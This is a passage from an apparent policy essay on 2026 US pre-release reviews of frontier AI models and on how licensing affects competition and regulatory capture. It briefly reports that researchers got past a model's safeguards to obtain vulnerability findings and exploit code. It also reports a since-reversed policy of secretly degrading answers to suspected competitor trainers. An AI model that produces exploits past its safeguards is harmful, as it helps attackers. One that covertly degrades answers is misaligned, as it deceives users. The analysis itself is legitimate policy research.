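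Anthropic explained the background on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said it then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same demonstration. It also wrote that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

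Anthropic had an obvious interest in these conclusions, and the government has published no evidence of its own. Even so, the directive was poorly suited to the reported danger. It barred only foreigners, although an American criminal could get around the safeguards in the same way. And if Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, can find the same flaws, removing Fable did little to hinder attackers.

The best argument for what officials did is that they could not have been sure of this on the evening of 12 June. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities. If the Amazon method had worked for a wide range of attacks, a delay of even a few days could have been harmful. That risk would justify a short pause while experts examined the report, but the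 controls lasted 18 days.

Anthropic spent part of that time training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was back on sale the next day.

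The United States lifted its controls on conditions, which Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to keep its commitments. Anthropic also promised early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work with the government's testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

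### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still restricted. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to limit the launch. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

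OpenAI began a preview the next day with about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much say officials had in choosing them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. In a memo to employees, Sam Altman wrote that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, said only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation.

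In the announcement, OpenAI also objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. The company had agreed to it because it believed this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That wording suggests OpenAI expected a refusal to delay broader release more than the preview would. OpenAI said it also wanted a phased release for safety reasons, because the model was a large step up in ability and benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use it. But Altman wrote publicly that the original plan had been to open access to everyone that day.

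CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given the company the "green light". According to Fortune (2026), Altman described his talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the preceding weeks as a "collaborative back and forth" and said OpenAI had made many changes during them. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

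A White House official disputed the whole description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". By this account, the tests and meetings were voluntary. But a week earlier, Lutnick had written in a post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

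Later in July the government appeared to take a larger part in choosing early users. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had run their own programmes to give security teams early access. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a repost of the CNBC story). A White House official again denied that the government approves releases.

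### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August. Three days later they went through it in a closed meeting with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) adds that only the companies at the meeting would learn the details. Some participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the remaining issues. Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, led the work together, with no single department in charge.

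The review leaves out open-weight models, at least for now. Government advisers told the companies so at the meeting, according to two people with knowledge of it, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. The exemption is hard to reconcile with the reasons for having a review, because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model as Anthropic withdrew Fable. It makes more sense if the open-weight models are well behind the frontier, but then they would probably fall below the threshold anyway, and only a model that reached it would need an exemption.

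On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts for security reasons, but wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could shape the market, help those companies capture their regulator and entrench their models. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, confirmed that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, drew the same conclusion as the coalition.

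This argument is strongest for a small company with a closed model. Such a company cannot tell how long to allow for a review, what evidence to prepare or how officials choose early users, but its largest competitors can. The order does at least let any developer ask the government whether its model qualifies. Open-weight developers lose less if the exemption holds, though their only evidence for it is press reports. Nobody has yet measured an effect on competition, and a few months would be too short to show one.

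Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, its legal authority and the list of participants, and sued on 1 September. One of its arguments for speed was that California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the government declined on 30 October to produce the key documents. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the records, which includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

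The government claimed three exemptions for that document, covering classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged or deliberative records within government. The first is open to question because Protect Democracy had argued that the order requires secrecy only for the testing method, and that officials had already described the framework to private companies. It is also unclear why an exemption for internal deliberation would cover a finished document that officials have discussed with more than ten companies.

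The framework appears to have still been unpublished in early December. In September, the White House added another voluntary arrangement, an accord on independent audits, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. How officials cleared the models that came after GPT-5.6 is uncertain. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleged that new models were going through the secret review in September. OpenAI had released its next major model, Astra, by September 9. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether officials held Astra to the same standard as GPT-5.6.

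### Voluntary programme or de facto licence

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the progressive Center for American Progress, made the fullest case that the practice amounts to licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argued that several steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The government now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Conner regards the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and he thinks OpenAI had them in mind when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

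Some on the right reached this view earlier. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, recalled calling the order a de facto involuntary licensing system when the president signed it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot really refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

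The administration's answer rests mainly on the text of the order. The clause on mandatory licensing leaves other laws alone, so Conner goes too far in calling the export controls a "stark contradiction" of it. Contrary to what the White House official told Axios, the order does not bar mandatory licensing; it only declines to authorise it. Both readings leave open how free developers are to refuse.

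A better test of any licence is whether refusing it stops the activity. The directive of 12 June clearly meets this test, since it took two models off the market within hours. The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear, because no law prevented OpenAI from launching on 26 June and nobody knows what officials would have done if it had. But this was still de facto licensing, because the company put off a planned launch, wrote that it disliked the process and went ahead after what it called a green light.

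Lutnick's letter to Anthropic is stronger evidence than anything in OpenAI's case. In it, he made cooperation on future models a condition of lifting the controls and reserved the power to restore them. Larkfield could decline to join the voluntary framework and risk only displeasing officials, but Anthropic would risk having to withdraw products it already sells.

However, both documented cases predate the framework, so they cannot show how it works. A settled procedure with a 30-day period might leave companies freer than they were in June, or it might make an improvised practice routine. Conner himself listed basic open questions in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

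According to Sobhan, the administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse the models, and the CIA director compared the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons. If that fear is sound, it is a reason for the government to have a power of approval, but it does not make the process voluntary. Conner accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to the secrecy and to leaving such power with a president alone.

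The label also has legal consequences. The government needs no special authority to test a model that a company freely offers, but it needs a statute if companies have no real choice. The withheld records include a draft order from May with a discussion of legal authorities, so officials evidently considered the question, but their conclusions are secret.

### Criteria, reasons, deadlines and appeal

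The 2026 reviews had little of what a licensing statute would normally provide: a stated standard for applicants to meet, a time limit for decisions, reasons for any refusal and a way to appeal.

| Feature | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Framework of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | None | None, and the tests are classified |
| Reasons | A letter without specifics | None published | Unknown |
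| Deadline | None made public; controls lasted 18 days | None made public; preview lasted 13 days | Up to 30 days' access before partners receive the model |
| Appeal | Possible court challenge to the directive | No formal decision to challenge | The order creates no enforceable rights |

The lack of criteria did practical harm in the Fable case. Developers expect that someone will eventually find a way round any safeguard, so officials need to judge how serious each bypass is. Anthropic noted that governments have no agreed standard for when to act, and warned that recalling a model over a narrow bypass would "essentially halt" new releases if officials did the same to every developer. It has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone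 could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would have scored low on at least the first measure.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. He blamed the government's lack of preparation, saying it had played down the risks and had not hired the experts it needed.

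The lack of published reasons is a particular problem here because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that officials were singling it out. The directive may have had nothing to do with that dispute. A published explanation would have let Anthropic's competitors judge whether they faced the same risk, and let a court see whether officials had treated similar cases the same way.

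A company can challenge an export control in court. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, though the government lifted the controls a week later. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI would have struggled to find anything to appeal against, because the White House maintains that it made no decision. An informal request can therefore leave a developer with less protection than a formal refusal would. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, by contrast, would come with a time limit, a hearing and access to the courts.

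### Lessons for a licensing law

Most of these faults come from the absence of a statute, so they are weak evidence against having one. On the day it lost its models, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but only under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner also wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and judicial review.

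A statute would not remove all the secrecy, because publishing the hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. A licensing agency would probably also keep its test questions classified, but publish the kind of ability it was looking for and the procedure it followed. The agency would still be part of the same executive branch, and even if the law required its officials to give reasons, they could give a respectable reason for an improper decision.

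The speed of the reviews is mildly encouraging for supporters of licensing. CAISI and OpenAI completed their extra testing in under two weeks, and Anthropic repaired a specific weakness in about the same time. Both reviews concentrated on hacking, where testers can see whether a model finds a known flaw. The reviews also had the attention of cabinet members and the help of two of the richest developers in the world. An ordinary agency would have to handle many more applicants with less help, and its tests for other dangers would be less conclusive.

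No one knows whether the delays made anyone safer. The answer depends on which flaws the early partners repaired before the public release, and on whether attackers would otherwise have used them. Neither the companies nor the government has published a count of the repaired flaws. A statute could, for example, require early partners to report how many serious flaws they found and fixed during the head start.

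The reviews weaken one common argument against licensing, in which the alternative to a licence is a market where developers release what they like. The government had strong powers over AI companies before anyone passed an AI law, and it used them once it was alarmed enough. If it would do so again in an emergency, the realistic alternative to a licensing statute may be approval by private letter. Congress could restrict those powers, but it would then have to decide what officials may do about a model that really is dangerous.

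## How licensing affects the number of competing developers

Howard, like Narayanan and Kapoor, warned in 2023 that licensing would leave the strongest AI models to a few companies. The size of this effect depends on how licences keep competitors out and how many competitors there would be without licensing. The United States has never licensed AI developers by statute, so the evidence comes from economic theory and other industries.

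### The market without a licence

In December 2026 only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models. Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek also train large models, so customers who don't need the strongest ones have more suppliers to choose from.

The list is so short partly because training is expensive. An A100 chip would need about 89 million hours at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Chips are often idle while they wait for data, and at 40% of full speed the run would take about 220 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $1 to $2 per hour, that comes to between $220 million and $440 million. Newer chips do the same work for less, but this estimate leaves out staff, data, experiments and failed attempts, and the newest models may need several times as many operations.

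Even the low figure is more than 200 times what Narayanan and Kapoor estimated for Falcon in 2023.

Frontier AI development became concentrated among three leading companies without a licensing law. Requiring a licence could reduce competition further by driving out one of the three or preventing a fourth from joining them.

### Four ways a licence can keep competitors out

A fixed compliance cost is the money a developer must spend on lawyers, secure facilities and tests to get and keep a licence, however much it sells. A cost of $50 million is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but all of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 million.

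A developer waiting for a license loses sales while still paying its staff. An incumbent, a company already established when the rule takes effect, can keep selling its previous model, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

Some licensing systems cap the number of licences, as New York City has long done for its yellow taxis. None of the AI proposals described so far sets a maximum, but a shortage of testers could have the same effect. If an agency could examine only six models a year and three incumbents each submitted two, a newcomer would have to wait for a free slot.

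When officials have discretion over who qualifies, an applicant can't be sure of approval even if it meets every published requirement. Companies that have dealt with them before can better guess what the officials will accept. The large companies briefed on the unpublished US framework had this advantage in 2026.

### What a fixed compliance cost does

Economists can estimate how many companies a market will support using a standard model that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Suppose the most any customer would pay for a unit of some AI service is 12, and a unit costs 2 to supply, leaving a gap of 10. Each extra unit sold lowers the market price by 1. The "market size" in this model is the square of the gap, which is 100.

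A single company would do best to sell 5 units at a price of 7. It would earn 5 on each, or 25 in all. If a second company enters, each sells about 3.3 units at a price of 5.33 and earns 11.1. In general, when there are *n* companies, each earns:

100 / (n + 1)²

Out of these earnings a company has to pay its fixed cost, *F*, which it owes however much it sells. For an AI developer this is mainly the cost of training. Companies keep entering as long as the next one can cover *F*, so the number that survive is:

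n = √(100/F) − 1, rounded down to a whole number

A licence that costs 0.5 adds 0.5 to *F*. The table shows how its effect depends on what companies were already paying.

| Fixed cost before the licence | Companies without the licence | Companies with the licence | Price without it | Price with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 9 | 2.71 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 3.43 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
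| 10 | 2 | 2 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

In the top row, the licence doubles the fixed cost and the number of companies falls by four. In the bottom row, it adds only 5% and both companies stay. Customers pay far more in the bottom row than in the top row, but they would without the licence too, because few companies can afford the fixed cost.

This result depends on rounding to a whole number of companies. If the fixed cost were 11, two companies could just survive, and the same licence would leave only one. So when fixed costs are high, a small licence fee usually doesn't change the number of companies, but occasionally it creates a monopoly.

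The model assumes that all companies are identical and sell the same product, that each decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given, and that the price falls steadily as total sales rise. It also assumes that companies know their costs in advance and enter only if they can cover them. AI developers fit none of these assumptions. Their products differ, and investors have funded years of losses hoping for later profits.

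The model also leaves out the possibility that customers would buy more from companies they trust. The effect would have to be large to offset the cost. In the top row, the market would have to grow from 100 to 196 for 13 companies to survive with the licence.

### Why delay, caps and discretion matter more at the frontier

The row with a fixed cost of 5 looks most like the present frontier, because it has three companies. Each earns 6.25 and has 1.25 left after paying its fixed cost. A compliance cost would have to exceed 1.25, or a quarter of the fixed cost, to drive out the third company. If the fixed cost were $1 billion, that threshold would be $250 million.

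A fairly short delay could do the same. Suppose two of the companies already have licences and the third is a newcomer. A new model sells for twelve months before better ones replace it, and the newcomer has to wait three of those months for approval. It earns nine-twelfths of 6.25, or about 4.7, which is less than the 5 it spent. Any wait longer than 2.4 months would keep it out.

Uncertainty about approval has much the same effect. If officials refuse one such applicant in four after it has paid for training, the newcomer's expected earnings are again about 4.7, and investors would probably put their money elsewhere. This is a point in favour of the training licence, because a company that officials refuse before training has lost much less money.

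A cap on licences does the most harm in a growing market. With four times as many customers, the market size is 400, and five companies can survive a fixed cost of 10 instead of two. Five can still survive if a licence costs 0.5. A cap of two licences would keep the number of companies at two and the price at 5.33, while competition among five would bring the price down to 3.67.

The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that when training is already very expensive, delay, caps and discretion threaten competition more than fees do. Fees matter more if the rule also covers developers well below the frontier, which is the usual reason for proposing to exempt small developers.

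### Licences for occupations

The broadest evidence on licensing concerns individual workers, because about one in five American workers has an occupational licence. States license different jobs. Minnesota, for instance, licenses dental assistants, while neighbouring Wisconsin does not. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) used these differences in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, comparing the share of workers with a licence in each occupation and state after allowing for general differences between occupations and between states.

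One estimate is that licensing everyone in a previously unlicensed occupation reduces employment in it by 29% and raises wages by 15%. By the same estimate, the total benefit that workers and customers get from the occupation falls by about 12%. Customers seem to value the licence, since they are willing to pay more for licensed workers, and this offsets about 80% of the rise in prices.

These are true licences, and they reduce the number of suppliers, but they only loosely resemble a licence for AI developers. The main barrier is the time a person has to spend in training, and a state that loses 29% of its dental assistants still has many left.

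The 12% loss does not apply to AI either, because Kleiner and Soltas assume that a bad worker harms only the customer, while harm to other people is the main reason for licensing AI. They also found signs that licensing does more good in occupations that more states license. When they extended this pattern to jobs that every state licenses, such as medicine, the benefits exceeded the costs.

### European privacy law

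Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, companies can handle personal data without a licence, but they have to follow detailed rules and can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. The law is a useful comparison because it imposes compliance costs and legal risk without an approval queue or a cap on the number of companies.

For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018 while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which outside suppliers each site used for services such as advertising, video and counting visitors. One week after the law took effect, sites were using 15% fewer suppliers, and the market among suppliers was 17% more concentrated. Google and Facebook gained market share because sites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers.

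By the end of 2018 both overall figures had returned to their earlier levels, but some categories had not. Advertising still had 6% fewer supplier relationships and was 6.3% more concentrated than before the law, while the use of privacy-related suppliers had more than doubled. The recovery may mean that the law affected competition only briefly, or that websites stopped worrying about enforcement, since regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Johnson and colleagues also point out that the use of suppliers had been growing for years, and that they had no clean comparison group to separate that growth from the law's effect.

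Concentration rose partly because customers chose large suppliers, which may have had better products or seemed legally safer. A hospital that had to answer for its AI supplier's compliance might likewise prefer a well-known developer, even if a small one had met the same rules.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a larger and longer effect among mobile apps. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and new entries fell by 47%. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

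Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing old and low-quality apps at the same time. They noted that about 117,000 apps disappeared on a single day more than a month before the law took effect, and that the total number of apps in Apple's store did not fall similarly. This is a serious objection to blaming the law for the disappearances. The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google's removals, because Janßen and colleagues show that entry also fell by about half in Apple's store. But entry began falling before May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues suggest, or the app market may have been maturing.

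App developers have low fixed costs, so they are near the top row of the table, where a compliance cost does the most damage. But one of the findings is also relevant to markets that are expensive to enter. Nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as entry overall. The Cournot model treats companies as interchangeable, so losing one matters only for its effect on the price. If success in AI is equally hard to predict, a licence could also keep out a company that would have built the best or safest model.

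### New banks in the United States

A bank charter is a true licence and applies to the whole company. A new American bank also needs deposit insurance from a federal agency, which reviews its business plan and holds it to the plan for some years. Across the states, the median application fee is only $3,000, while the median starting capital requirement is $1.5 million.

The United States gained an average of more than 130 new banks a year from 1976 to 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. Critics blamed the regulations that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Adams and Gramlich (2014) tested this claim in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, using data on the population, income and new banks of every US county, together with interest rates and the dates of major banking laws.

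For 2006, before the crisis, their model predicts 136 new banks. With the weak economy and low interest rates of 2013, but no new regulation, it predicts 34. Economic conditions alone would therefore have caused 75% of the fall. With the healthy economy of 2006 and whatever else changed from 2010 onwards, it predicts nine, a fall of 94%. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because many possible founders had both reasons to stay away.

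The second result combines the effect of regulation with that of everything else that changed at about the same time, such as investors' fear of risk. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could explain anything from none of the fall to 93% of it. Existing banks also opened fewer branches in new areas, which rules that applied only to new banks cannot explain.

Later events cast doubt on the economic explanation too. Interest rates rose above 5% in 2023 and the economy grew, yet new banks averaged fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) examined the years from 1960 to 2023 and concluded that technology was the main cause of the decline in new banks. Large banks can spread the cost of software over more customers and serve distant ones online, so a small town no longer needs its own bank.

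The study compared the factors by estimating how a typical upward swing (one standard deviation) in each would change the number of new banks, starting from 182 a year. More investment in information technology would cut that number by 88, higher starting capital by 57, and more pages of federal regulation by 34. These estimates are rough because the study has only 64 yearly observations, and investment in technology grew so much over the period that its estimated effect may reflect other long-term changes. The page count also covers regulation of the whole economy, not just banking.

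Despite these doubts, banking offers two lessons for AI. A licence can coexist with plenty of new competition, since banks needed one throughout the decades when more than a hundred new banks opened every year. Newcomers can also disappear when technology favours large companies, even if the rules hardly change. Jones and colleagues expect that large cuts in regulation and capital requirements would not bring new banks back to their earlier numbers. Similarly, abolishing a licence for frontier AI might do little to help a company that cannot afford the chips.

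### Approval of medical devices

Medical devices are the closest comparison, because companies need permission from the FDA to sell many new products. The agency sorts devices into three classes. The riskiest, Class III, generally need approval based on clinical evidence. Most Class II devices need a less demanding clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities.

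*Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of a new kind spent 34% longer in review than later ones, or 7.2 months. The delay cost upwards of 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. The newness of the technology explained little of the delay, and approvals became faster once the FDA published guidelines on what applicants should submit. An earlier draft, *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014), put the improvement for later applicants at about 40%. Companies short of money seem to have avoided going first, since their share was 25% to 52% lower among first applicants than among later ones.

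Licensing could help or hurt smaller AI developers. The first models with a new dangerous ability will probably come from the largest developers, so they would face the longest reviews, and smaller rivals could then win approval more quickly. But the smaller rivals benefit only if the agency publishes what it has learned. If it keeps its criteria secret, every newcomer has to work out the requirements for itself.

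*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared types of device that the FDA moved into a lower class with similar types that stayed where they were. When devices moved from Class III to Class II, the number of companies making their first application rose by 600%, and patents and new devices increased by between 140% and 337%, depending on the comparison group. The least experienced companies submitted about 850% more devices, while the most experienced submitted 50% more. This fits the idea that a demanding review hinders newcomers most.

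The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were tiny. Before the change, each type of device attracted 0.1 new companies a year, so a rise of 600% means roughly one every year and a half instead of one a decade. The result also rests on only 12 types of device. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which responds to an earlier version, notes that new entrants supplied only about 30% of the additional devices. Most of the extra competition came from companies that had already dealt with the FDA.

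Moving a medical device from Class II to Class I generally replaces the need for permission with registration, so this change comes closest to abolishing a licence. After such moves, the number of new companies filing patents rose by 72%, and the prices of medical procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. The estimated fall in prices is less than half as large when human coders, rather than a language model, match the devices to procedures. Moving devices from Class III to Class II brought in more companies but had no clear effect on prices.

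However, the FDA chose to reclassify devices that it already considered relatively safe, and many had been in use for decades. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II makes it more dangerous, on average, until the type is about 30 years old. ChatGPT is only four years old, so his results are poor evidence that a new and fast-changing technology can do without review, though they are good evidence that lighter rules bring in competitors.

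Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young medical device companies, which spent an average of $75 million on FDA requirements for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device. Review of Class II devices also delayed sales by ten months. For an AI developer with a fixed cost of $1 billion, an extra $75 million would raise that cost by 7.5%, well below the 25% increase that would drive out the third company in the model. A ten-month delay, however, would be about four times as long as the newcomer could survive.

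An AI review need not take that long, since officials cleared GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 in less than three weeks each. A new developer's chances would depend on whether an agency could review an unfamiliar company as quickly.

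## Who gains power when few developers are approved

Market share is only one measure of a developer's power. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, could have few customers and still be powerful if its staff could break into computer systems that nobody else could, or if officials relied on it to explain what the safety rules should be. Officials would also have power over Larkfield if it needed their approval for every new model. Critics of licensing expect it to increase these kinds of power. Supporters reply that much of this power already exists and that a public agency could limit it.

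### Howard's argument about access

Howard distinguishes having a model from having access to a service. Someone with the full model can retrain it on new data, study and edit its parameters, and use it for anything, while a customer of a service such as ChatGPT gets only what the company allows. Howard thinks a law that demands safe models inevitably divides people this way, because nobody can build a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, that is impossible to misuse. A developer can therefore comply only by keeping the model to itself and selling a restricted service.

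A licensing requirement would then limit the full models to a few organisations. Newcomers would need permission to build anything as good as the best existing model, and no developer could promise that an open-weight model would stay safe, because its users could retrain it. The licensed companies could use their models to build better ones faster than anyone outside, so the gap would grow. Howard expects people without access to seek it through theft, bribery, or jobs at the companies and agencies that control the models. In the worst case, he writes, a few groups become more powerful than any state, and the struggle over access turns violent.

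This is compatible with Howard's view that licensing cannot stop models from spreading, although the two seem to conflict. A licence might fail to stop thieves and rich organisations but still restrict universities, small companies and ordinary people who obey the law.

He limits the argument to a future in which AI becomes by far the most powerful technology in history. If AI is merely important, he thinks licensing would at worst be unnecessary and lead to some regulatory capture, and that "we can live with it". His conclusion therefore depends on four premises: that AI becomes extremely powerful, that full access is worth much more than a restricted service, that licensing is what limits full access to a few, and that a lead in AI helps the leader extend it.

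### How the premises have held up since 2023

Howard thought there was plenty of time and cited a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative general AI by 2043. Very powerful AI arrived much sooner, at least in hacking, with models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them helps show how much full access is worth. Partners with Mythos have a large advantage in the areas that Fable's safeguards cover, such as security work that Fable blocks, and a smaller one in other tasks, such as drafting contracts. Customers of a restricted service also depend on decisions they may not know about. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), recounts that Anthropic had a policy that could secretly worsen some answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system,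 and that it reversed the policy after researchers objected.

The premise about licensing is the weakest, because access to the strongest models narrowed without a licensing law. In 2023 Howard put the cost of training a model like GPT-4 at about $100 million. He noted that even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford this, since it would take about 1.4% of its $7 billion annual revenue. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions, and $2 billion would be 29% of the same company's annual revenue. Cost alone has shut out many of the organisations that Howard expected to compete.

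Models that anyone can download have stayed fairly close to the frontier. Howard wrote in July 2023 that the best of them matched second-tier commercial models but not GPT-4. The best are now Chinese and only months behind the frontier. If a licence stopped American companies from publishing their models' weights, people could still get a full model, but they would depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing theirs.

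The feedback Howard described is real, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. So far it has not left everyone else years behind. However, a rival can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. A rival six months behind has 71% of the leaders' ability on some measure if that ability doubles every year, but only 25% if it doubles every three months.

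A licence could widen or narrow this gap, depending on what it covers. Under a release licence, Larkfield's researchers could use a finished model during a three-month review while their competitors could not even rent it. A licence that also covered internal use would remove that advantage, and letting outside researchers use the model during the review would reduce it. Howard's argument is a good reason to worry about closed models and release licences in particular, but a weaker reason to oppose every kind of licence.

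### Regulatory capture

Howard also warns that the industry could capture an "undemocratic licensing board". *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler, gives the classic explanation of how this happens, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there.

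Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Every industry has a reason to want the government's help, because a government can force people to do things and a company can't. He argued that an industry would seek rules rather than money because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who take a share of it, while a rule that keeps newcomers out leaves the whole benefit to existing companies. He estimated that American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, and that the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash if refiners had not had to share it with every new refinery.

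He pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. He also compared the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, and limits tended to be stricter in states where the average rail journey was short and looser in states with many farm trucks. Each rule cost an ordinary voter too little to be worth fighting, while the railways and farmers had a lot at stake.

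Later researchers accept that capture happens but object to inferring it from who gains. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (2014), describe the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. The decision protected existing stations from competition and became a standard example of capture. When Moss and a colleague examined the records, they found no evidence that broadcasters had applied improper pressure, and they found that listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted the decision.

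Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a rule prevents harm worth 100 and costs 40, so the public gains 60. If industry influence removes 20 of the benefit, the capture is weak, because the public still gains 40. If it removes 70, the capture is strong, because the public loses 10 and would be better off without the rule. They suspect that strong capture is rare. An AI licensing agency that somewhat favoured incumbents could therefore still be worth having if it prevented enough harm.

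An agency can also lean towards industry without any pressure, because it depends on the industry's knowledge. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) presents a theoretical model in which an agency can learn about its subject only by watching how a company regulates itself. The more complex the subject, the closer the agency's decisions come to what the company wants. If the agency and the company want different things, the company also puts less effort into regulating itself, because it fears that officials will use the results against it.

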